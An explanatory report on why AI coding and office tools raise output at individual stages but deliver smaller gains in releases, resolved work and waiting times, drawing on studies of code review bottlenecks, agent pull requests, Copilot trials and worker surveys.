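With the fitted weight of 0.75, a single layer passes on more of the gain. Its output rises by 52% when its input is 2.8 times as large, and can rise by at most 59%. But code has to pass through five layers to become a release, and we calculate that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5% in this model. The 228% rise in lines of code from autocomplete gives a 9.1% rise in releases, compared with a measured rise of 10%. On these numbers, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases possible from faster writing alone.

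A tool that helps at a later layer has fewer layers left before release. In the same model, an unlimited supply of pull requests could raise releases by up to 32%. Interactive agents raised pull requests by 65%. After the last two layers, the model predicts that this increase gives 21% more releases, compared with the measured 20%. If the model is right, those layers passed on about as much of the gain in 2025 as in 2022, and agents did better because they brought more work to the pull request stage. But the match is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 34% more projects, compared with the measured 26%.

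The elasticity is estimated from only five numbers from one tool, and the fit assumes that θ and σ are the same at every layer. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The formula also holds effort at the later layers fixed, but developers who write code faster can spend more time testing. If they did, some of the measured gain came from that extra effort, and the stages are even harder to substitute for one another than an elasticity of 0.25 implies.

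### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have long studied production in which one poor stage holds back the rest. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory is named after the rubber seals that failed in the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, as Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. In the theory, a failure at any step ruins the whole product, so the overall chance of success is the chances at each step multiplied together.

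If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, about 60% of products are sound. Making one step perfect raises this to 63%, while letting one step slip to 80% lowers it to 50%. A coding tool that produces more but slightly worse code can therefore lose more through lower reliability than it gains through speed.

Tests don't catch every failure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent writing scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that greater use of AI in the survey was associated with higher delivery throughput but less stable delivery, though a survey can't establish that AI caused either.

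When automation makes some steps in a chain cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable, as the economist David Autor argued in 2015 (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that workers can spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. If someone divides 40 hours equally among ten tasks and a machine takes over one, each remaining task gets almost half an hour more. The gain may then be better work rather than more of it, which a count of releases would miss.

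Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the same logic to whole economies. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Demirer and colleagues cite Jones's result that if AI fully automates tasks accounting for a share s of spending, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's limit with spending in place of time. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2%.

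Under this formula, the largest gains come last. Automating 90% of the work allows ten times the output, and automating 95% allows twenty times. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. An organisation that automates one stage at a time could likewise see modest gains for a long time and then large ones.

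The gain from AI also depends on where the automated steps fall in the workflow. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain, and a person has to check the work whenever AI hands it over. Suppose AI can do three of six steps. If the three are next to one another, the person checks once, but if human steps separate them, the person checks three times. It can even be worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better, if that joins two chains. Existing AI use fits this theory, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

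### What the release count leaves out

The release estimates cover only a small part of the sample. Demirer and colleagues measured each developer's change relative to that person's earlier average, so they had to exclude anyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. This left about 12% of agent adopters. The release figures therefore leave out people who used an agent to finish and publish a first program, which is one of the ways AI might help most.

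The researchers measure a developer's releases each week by counting how many of the projects the developer committed to in the previous twelve weeks published a release. A colleague's release therefore counts, and two releases by one project in the same week count as one. Developers with interactive agents worked on 26% more projects, so some of their extra releases might have happened without their contributions.

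Release counts also ignore what each release contains. A project that releases once a month on a fixed schedule will have the same count even if each version contains twice as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking percentages to human bottlenecks, but fixed schedules would produce the same pattern. The study has no direct measure of software quality that could separate the two explanations.

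Release frequency doesn't measure lead time, the time between a request for a change and its release. If a project releases every four weeks, a change that is ready at a random moment waits two weeks on average for the next release. Releasing 20% more often cuts that wait by a little over two days. But if changes now queue longer for review, the user who asked for the feature could still wait longer overall. The study uses GitHub records of when developers opened pull requests and published releases, but it doesn't link a release to the request behind it.

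All of this activity took place in public repositories. Using internal GitHub data, Demirer and colleagues found that their method identified only 24% of people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, though it covered 73% of those people's use of the agent. Many companies keep their code private and have more approval steps than volunteer projects, so the pass-through inside a company could differ. The comparison with the previous year also can't rule out the effects of other changes between the two years, such as the spread of ChatGPT soon after the autocomplete group signed up.

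Demirer and colleagues disclosed that two of the three researchers, Demirer and Musolff, are paid research consultants for Microsoft. The results were still unfavourable to the company, whose interactive agent did worst on commits and had almost no effect on releases.

### More apps, but no more users

Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to find out whether the extra software reaches anyone. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps was between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and it reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though that rise began before agents arrived. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

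The researchers added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months, measured by downloads for Android and Chrome and by the number of ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. The totals stayed flat on the two phone stores and fell on Chrome, where they had already been falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

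This has two possible explanations. The additional apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish an app but developers still have to test it, polish it and find out what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited attention and app stores can promote only so many products. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They add that the agents were barely a year old when the data ended, and that users may need longer to find new apps.

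But they go too far when they say the figures rule out a benefit to users from a wider choice of apps. If the number of new Apple apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Seven of every hundred additional apps would reach that threshold, and some of those may suit their users better than anything available before.

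App-store counts are also limited evidence about most organisations. They leave out software that a company writes for its own staff, and the researchers counted only new apps, so improvements to existing ones are missing too.

### Newer models and later stages

The gains in coding grew as the models improved. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits settled while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's newest Opus models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early autocomplete users, whose tool ran on the same model throughout, showed no such rise, so better models are a more likely cause than practice with the tool. The researchers did not publish a similar breakdown for releases, so it isn't clear whether better models raised the share of coding gains that reached releases or only the number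 of commits.

Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages. Their table already has one example, autonomous agents, which raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34% because they open pull requests themselves.

Companies can also move people instead of waiting for better tools. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and shift resources to the end of the process, where developers merge, release and maintain software. As with moving one coder in the team of ten, this works only if the people who move can do the later jobs. Demirer thinks AI can help with steps such as approvals as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. But reviewing a change to a large program often does, and a person still has to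 review an agent's pull request before it is merged into the main code.

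## Code review as the new queue

GitHub and similar systems time-stamp the stages a developer's change passes through before it reaches users, so waits are easier to see in software than in a claims office. *Coding* runs from the first commit until the developer opens a pull request. *Pickup* is the wait until a colleague first looks at it. *Review* runs from that first look until someone merges or closes the pull request, including any time the developer spends on revisions. *Deployment* then puts the merged change into the version that users run.

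The reviewer reads the change, comments on it, and approves it or sends it back. Review catches mistakes and helps other people on the team learn what the code now does. If an agent cuts coding from six hours to one, but the reviewer only looks at new pull requests first thing in the morning, the change may merge at the same time as before.

### Slower reviews at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines how work changed after firms adopted AI coding tools, using data from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar appointments and tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work.

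Firms adopted the tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton use this staggered timing in a difference-in-differences design, which compares early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if both groups would have followed similar paths without the tools. Administrative delays are a decent reason to think they would have, although a firm that expects a busy year might also speed up its approval process.

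Assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, raised commits by 9%. Their effects on lines of code (12%) and pull requests (5%) were not statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Neither kind of tool significantly raised the number of Jira issues that firms resolved, or the number of epics (whole projects or features). An issue counts as resolved once the work is in production, so this measure is closer to what users receive than a count of merged code is. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the issues had become larger.

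They blame code review. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that review time rose by 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the new figures, which are all larger.

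| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, and last month of data | 718, March 2026 | 655, August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Jira issues resolved | no significant change, at most 12% more | 13.7% more, borderline significant |
| Review time | 49% longer | 56.1% longer |

The November estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper bound. The difference could come from five more months of data, with newer models in use, or from the change in the set of firms. In the November version, nearly two-fifths of the rise in pull requests carried through to resolved issues.

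In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. With 35.7% more pull requests each waiting 56.1% longer for approval, Little's law implies about twice as many unapproved pull requests at any moment.

### How more code can mean fewer finished changes

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes the quality of the code that reaches reviewers as well as the amount. Lower quality matters because a change that goes back for revision joins the queue again. In its simplest form the argument is

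changes merged = review hours available ÷ (hours per round × rounds per change)

Suppose developers open 100 pull requests a month, each round of review takes an hour, and one in ten changes needs a second round. Reviewers then need 110 hours, which is all the time they have. If agents raise the number of pull requests to 123 and one in five needs a second round, reviewers need 148 hours. With only 110 hours available, they can finish about 92 changes, 8% fewer than before, and the review backlog grows by about 31 changes a month.

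To merge all 123 changes, the team needs a third more review hours, and the obvious people to supply them are those who now write code faster. Firms seem to have shifted labour in this way. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. The August version found no significant effect on employment, so existing staff probably did the extra reviewing.

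If those estimates count hours, reviewers spent only about 6% more time on each pull request, since there were 35.7% more of them. Yet each pull request took 56% longer to be approved. Most of the added delay would then come from changes waiting in a queue or going back and forth, and little of it from closer reading.

Moving people into review also has limits. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, according to Woodruff, and a newcomer can't take over that work in a week. Chen and Stratton simulate software output to 2031. Output rises 57.8% and then levels off if reviewing stays as fast as it is now, but rises 341.4% if reviewing speeds up as much as coding does. Five-year projections from a model fitted to such a fast-changing period deserve little trust as forecasts, but the gap between the two scenarios suggests how much depends on review.

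### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, which makes it a favourable case.

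The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. An active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement, an increase of 2.09 times. The company's spending on Claude Code grew much faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so the tool cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

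Little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Comparing each person with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same month puts the gain at about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. More conservative estimates, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the gain at about 1.1 to 1.2 times. Most of the gain came in newer code. In repositories created before 2022, the rise was 12% and not statistically significant, which is consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers on mature projects.

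The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share of tiny ones fell, which suggests that developers weren't splitting changes to meet the public target. Developers were also active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

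| Share of pull requests with | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests that drew a written comment from a colleague still rose by about two-thirds, so the company was doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment, which fits the theory that busy reviewers check less.

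Quality measures did not worsen. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence only against a sudden collapse in quality. Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and He and colleagues had no records of outages or other incidents. The heaviest use of AI came in the last few months of the data, which left little time for slower problems to surface.

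### Where the extra hours went

He and colleagues timed each stage, and compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-made with others by the same person in the same month. They also adjusted for size, because the AI-made ones were about 56% larger and bigger changes attract more review. These are the differences after the mandate began:

| Stage | AI-made pull requests |
|---|---|
| Coding (first commit to opening) | 3% shorter |
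| Pickup (opening to first human look) | 15% longer |
| Review (first human look to merge or closure) | 20% longer |
| First commit to merge or closure | 22% longer |

The analysis uses logarithms, so the total can exceed each of its parts. The AI-made changes got about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that more changes went back to their authors. Reviewers here may have been asking questions about code that nobody on the team had written by hand, though the changes labelled as AI-made could also simply have been harder.

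The 3% saving may look small for a tool that speeds up coding because measurement starts at the first commit, and an agent can do much of its work before then. The measurement therefore misses part of the stage that AI shortens most.

The pickup figure probably understates how much the queue grew. AI-made and hand-written changes wait for the same reviewers, so a longer queue delays both and barely changes the difference between their waits. Chen and Stratton compared whole firms before and after adoption, which captures this shared delay, and in their November version the pickup wait grew by 60%.

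He and colleagues report that the company's 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge, the time within which nine in ten changes were merged, rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026. For changes that received a written comment from a colleague, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because these slower changes had become a much smaller share of the total.

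Customers might still be better off. Part of a feature's lead time passes before the first commit, while the request waits in a backlog. If developers finish twice as many changes, they may reach each request sooner, and that could outweigh an extra ten hours in review. Neither study reports this wait. Jira records when each issue was created and resolved, so firms could calculate it themselves.

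### Vendors' figures and the DORA surveys

Companies that sell engineering analytics publish similar numbers. Dubach's *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved* describes a June 2025 Faros AI analysis of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their pull requests were 154% larger, review took 91% longer, and there were 9% more bugs. Delivery measures for the whole organisation stayed flat.

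Faros AI's figures point in the same direction as Chen and Stratton's results, but the sizes of the effects are less trustworthy. Faros AI sells a product that finds hidden bottlenecks, so it benefits when managers believe they have one. More seriously, teams that use AI heavily differ from teams that don't in more than their AI use. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters opened nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers before they started using the tools, so anyone who compared the two groups afterwards would have credited AI with a lead that already existed. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from GitClear, another analytics company, that amount to roughly four times the code for about a tenth more delivered value. GitClear's Bill Harding attributes some of that tenth to the AI group having more of the stronger developers.

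Estimates from Jellyfish's data can differ widely depending on the method. *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports that full adoption of AI coding tools was associated with 113% more pull requests across more than 500 companies. When Chen and Stratton followed firms on Jellyfish's platform over time, the rise after adopting agents was 23%, or 35.7% in the later version of their paper. Some of the gap is to be expected, because a firm can buy a tool that half its engineers ignore. For that to explain the whole gap, adopting firms would have to be using the tools at about a fifth to a third of the full-adoption level.

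Jellyfish wrote of the paper's January version, which covered 100,000 engineers, that pull requests were moving faster and cycle times were shrinking. But the later versions, which cover far more engineers and more months of agent use, show review getting slower.

A small trial inside the company points the same way. Jellyfish switched on an AI reviewer, Cursor's Bugbot, for 18 engineers, who then produced more than twice as many pull requests. They weren't writing more code, only shipping it in smaller pieces. Their median cycle time was 17.8 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for the others. By Little's law, twice as many pull requests taking three times as long means about six times as many open at once, although the law uses averages and these are medians. Jellyfish attributes the delay to competition for human reviewers and doesn't see it as a quality problem. It is still a responsiveness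 problem, and a dashboard that counts only pull requests would show the trial as a doubling of output.

Google's DORA programme relies on surveys instead of time stamps. Dubach cites its 2024 report, in which each 25-point rise in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in delivery throughput and a 7.2% drop in delivery stability. In the later survey mentioned in the previous section, the throughput result had turned positive, but the stability result was still negative. Improvements in people's skills and in the tools may explain the change in throughput, but survey associations of a percent or two can also change sign for unrelated reasons. The link with instability is harder to dismiss because it persisted, and it seems to conflict with the flat revert rates that He and colleagues found. Both findings can be true if teams usually respond to unstable releases with hurried repairs instead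 of reverts.

### Why agents' pull requests merge faster in public projects

In public repositories, agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's, a pattern that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in a collection of GitHub projects. Who checks the pull requests partly explains this speed, which looks like the opposite of a review bottleneck.

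In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who reviewed the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable share for people's own pull requests was 21.5%. A developer who has been waiting for an agent to finish can start reviewing the result at once. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review at all. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. Public projects thus became stricter about reviewing agents' work, while the company with the doubling target became less strict.

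Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can reverse when the definitions change. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as an author checking their own work. Both definitions are defensible, and a bigger sample wouldn't settle which one to use.

Time to merge also excludes pull requests that are never merged. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) counted 9,428 closed pull requests by five agents in popular Python projects up to November 2025 in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* People merged 77% of them overall, but the rate varied widely. The last column gives the number of pull requests closed for each one merged.

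| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged | Closed for each one merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% | 1.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% | 1.4 |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% | 1.9 |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% | 2.6 |

Excluding Codex, the merge rate is 55%. The models behind these products have since changed, and the ranking may reflect how people use the products as much as the quality of the code. For example, if a product lets users check the result before opening a pull request, they can discard bad results before they are counted. Still, a rejected change can take up a maintainer's attention and leave the original request unanswered, and median time to merge captures neither.

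Agents also get different work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly give them repetitive, well-defined tasks, and that changes for such narrow tasks generally merge more often than changes that need wide knowledge of the project. Studies disagree about whether agents' changes are smaller, and at the company with the doubling target they were larger.

Both patterns can also occur in the same queue. Suppose people's changes take 20 hours to merge before agents arrive. Once they arrive, half of all changes come from agents and merge in 10 hours, while people's take 40 because their reviewers are busier. Agents' changes now merge four times faster than people's, but the average change takes 25 hours, which is longer than before. Comparing agents' changes with people's can't detect this slowdown, because the agents have delayed the changes used as the baseline.

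### Can an AI reviewer take over?

Many teams have responded to the extra code by having AI review it. According to Osmani, GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, after a tenfold increase in under a year, and an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub.

An AI reviewer can help even if people check code as thoroughly as before. It comments within minutes and the author fixes the obvious faults, so the human reviewer has less to send back. This lowers the number of rounds per change in the formula above. The Bugbot trial is consistent with this, since Jellyfish counted 39% fewer requests for changes. But human reviewers were still scarce, and pull requests still waited for them.

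The other way is to let the AI's approval replace a person's, which shortens the queue directly. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began to route some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and the overall delay fell. Automated review relieved the bottleneck for the changes that people no longer reviewed, but the changes that colleagues commented on still took longer than before the surge.

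In Chen and Stratton's November data on 655 firms, 79.1% used AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. Reviews took longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Reported bugs per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had argued days earlier that most overloaded teams end up approving changes without reading them, withdrew the claim after seeing these figures.

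That may concede slightly too much. If the comment count includes automated comments, AI reviewers could have produced the entire rise by writing about 28% of all comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments, and the researchers excluded them for this reason. Bots can also distort measures of waiting time. If a dashboard counts a bot's reply as the first review, the recorded pickup time falls to seconds while the author waits as long as ever for a colleague. Firms that pay for engineering analytics are also probably more disciplined than most, as Woodruff points out. Even so, the typical firm in this sample seems to have kept checking, and a firm with a public output target would plausibly be quicker to stop.

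Code review also spreads knowledge of the code, a benefit that bug counts don't measure. People who know the code from writing or reading it earlier do most of the reviewing. If AI both writes and approves the changes, fewer people learn the code, and the company eventually has fewer qualified reviewers. Some practitioners worry about this in the articles and Reddit threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. The researchers used those documents to build a theory that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and nobody has yet tested it against outcomes.

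Managers who want the 341% rather than the 58% can speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or they can let more changes through unread. Woodruff notes that the two approaches look identical on a dashboard of approval times. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review. A company that does this can count failures among those changes separately.

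## Email, meetings and what happens to the time saved

A programmer who writes code faster still needs a colleague to review it, and other office work depends on colleagues in many smaller ways. An accountant can use an AI tool to summarise a long email thread without asking anyone, but can't shorten the Monday meeting unless everyone else in it agrees on what to leave out.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied which habits office workers change when only a few people in a firm get Microsoft 365 Copilot. This tool adds AI to Outlook email, Teams video meetings and Word documents, and is different from GitHub Copilot, which programmers use.

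### A trial in 66 firms

The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences at the time. Each firm agreed to distribute at least 50 of them at random among workers it had recruited for the study, and to keep that assignment unchanged for six months. Half of the workers got access.

Microsoft's products record when someone reads email, joins a video meeting or edits a document, so the researchers didn't have to ask people how long things took. The researchers couldn't see the content of any work. Three of the four worked for Microsoft, which reviewed the paper for privacy but gave them full discretion over the results.

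Workers with access used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, and 10% never used it. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use much better than the worker's industry or earlier habits, perhaps because some firms trained and encouraged their staff more than others.

### Less time on email, but no faster replies

Before the trial, the workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and Dillon and colleagues estimated that regular users, who used it in more than half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. In the first version of the paper, which covered 6,000 workers, the two savings were 1.4 and 3 hours. The current abstract reports a smaller saving of two hours a week in the second half of the trial, among the 80% of workers who used the tool.

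These estimates differ partly because they define a user differently. The 3.6 hours is 1.3 hours divided by the 36% or so of workers who became regular users because they had access, the same kind of division as in the Alibaba experiment. This credits the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional Copilot users also saved time. Two hours is the safer figure, and it implies a saving of about 1.6 hours for the average worker with access in those months.

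Even two hours may be slightly too high, because Copilot can also search a worker's email from a separate chat window, and some email work may have moved there from Outlook.

The people waiting for a reply gained much less. According to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, workers took 16.4 hours on average to answer an email before the trial. Regular users of Copilot answered about 28 minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data are consistent with replies arriving anywhere from an hour sooner to a few minutes later. Workers replied to about as many conversations as before.

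Most of the delay in answering an email, as with a patient's message, comes before anyone opens it, so writing the answer faster hardly helps the sender. Regular users also did their email in fewer sessions, which gave them almost four more hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least 30 minutes. They spent about 50 minutes less on email outside normal hours. Both changes are good for workers and could easily have delayed replies, so it is mildly encouraging that replies didn't get slower.

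### Documents and meetings

The researchers also measured how long documents took from creation to completion, which is close to lead time. Documents with a single author took six or seven days before the trial, and Copilot did not change that. Documents that at least one colleague also edited took twelve days, and regular Copilot users finished those about three days (25%) sooner.

Three days is far more than anyone could save by typing faster. The researchers suggest that Copilot may help people keep up with colleagues' edits and outstanding tasks. That would shorten the periods when a shared document sits untouched, which make up most of the twelve days. However, the estimate comes from fewer than 2,000 workers, because over half of the participants didn't use Word regularly. Completion times across all documents didn't fall significantly. The May 2025 abstract listed moderately faster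 documents among the main findings, but the current one doesn't mention them. The three-day saving is promising but needs to be replicated.

Workers spent 5.2 hours a week in Teams meetings before the trial and about the same during it, although they used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program. One explanation Dillon and colleagues consider is that teams do more of their work in meetings when meetings improve. If the AI takes the notes, a team may choose to brainstorm together instead of separately, which would use up any time saved. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had already suggested this in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*.

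The researchers favour the other explanation, that workers changed what they could without anyone's agreement, such as how they handled their inbox. They didn't change how long meetings lasted or who took the lead on a document, because that required coordinating with colleagues. If people had been moving work into meetings, the mix of meetings should have changed, and the researchers found little sign of that.

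A direct test of the coordination explanation would compare teams in which everyone has the tool with teams in which one person does. The trial could barely do this because the median worker with access had only one close colleague who also had it. The researchers found no significant differences when they split the workers by how many of their close colleagues had Copilot, but even in the half with more such colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The results for shared documents also don't fit the explanation well, because the largest time saving came from work that several people do together.

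### Danish workers' time, hours and pay

Two hours saved a week would be about 5% of a 40-hour week, and Denmark has unusually good records for tracing where that time goes. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers about AI chatbots in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, teachers, journalists, office clerks and software developers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of each person's earnings and hours.

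In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. This is much less than in most single-task experiments, where researchers choose a task that suits the tool.

Chatbot users earned between 4% and 9% more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When the researchers compared changes since then, they found no effect on earnings, hourly wages or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. (The 2025 version claimed to rule out anything above 1%.) The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change their total hours either.

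Users probably didn't turn the 3% time saving into shorter paid hours, because recorded hours would then have fallen by more than the estimates allow. Unpaid evening work could still have fallen, as it did in the Copilot trial, since a register of hours wouldn't necessarily show it. The study also leaves open whether users produced more, because earnings are a poor measure of output and a worker can finish more without getting a rise. Answering that question requires evidence on whole firms' output and revenue.

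In the survey, users could give several answers about what they did with the time they saved. About 85% spent some of it on other tasks in their job. About 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure time.

Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% had taken on new tasks, compared with roughly 17% of users whose employers promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of reviewing AI output or making sure its use was ethical and legal. Another 26% involved fitting chatbots into existing work, for example by writing a policy on their use.

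### National surveys and government trials

Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed US workers in November 2024 for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. People who had used generative AI in the previous week thought it had saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including the majority who hadn't used it, the saving was 1.4%, or about 34 minutes.

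The average time saved across the workforce depends as much on how many people use AI as on how much time each user saves. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current use widespread but shallow. Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half have adopted it. People doing nearly the same job therefore often work in different ways, which makes it harder for a team to change a shared routine.

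Several governments have tried Microsoft 365 Copilot on their own staff. In a trial across the British civil service in late 2024, 20,000 participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, again a little over two hours a week. The American figure is also self-reported. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up, so agreement between surveys is weak evidence that they are right. The Copilot trial's records of email time are better evidence that a saving of this size is plausible, at least for people who write a lot of email.

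Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a separate pilot with 1,000 licences. Its 2025 evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Measuring this wasn't a main aim, and the department collected little data on it, so the pilot could easily have missed a real gain.

The department also compared staff with and without Copilot on set tasks. Copilot users wrote summaries faster and better, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, so correcting them may have used up the time saved. The Australian Treasury's 2024 trial, with about 200 volunteers, is even weaker evidence. Participants used the tool less than they had expected to, and the evaluation relied heavily on their own accounts.

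### Which uses of two hours shorten a wait

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them on email and meetings, leaving 30 hours for requests from colleagues. On average 27 requests arrive each week at random times, and each takes exactly an hour, so the analyst is busy for 90% of those 30 hours. If email and meetings are spread evenly over the week, the waiting-time formula from the section on queues gives an average wait of six working hours before the analyst starts on a request.

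Now AI saves the analyst two hours of email a week. We calculated the wait for several ways of using them.

| Use of the two hours | Requests finished a week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | 27 | 6.0 hours |
| Kept free for requests as they arrive | 27 | 3.4 hours |
| Two extra requests a week | 29 | 6.0 hours |
| More care on each request | 27 | 6.5 hours |
| More care, and one request fewer comes back each week | 26 | 4.6 hours |
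| Checking AI text, or other work that nobody is waiting for | 27 | 6.0 hours |
| Going home two hours earlier | 27 | 6.0 hours |

Keeping the saved time free shortens the wait most, by 44%, because the analyst is less often busy when a request arrives. A manager may see this as waste, since the analyst finishes no more work than before and is idle more often. Mark Harris recommended more emergency doctors than the minimum because of the same trade-off.

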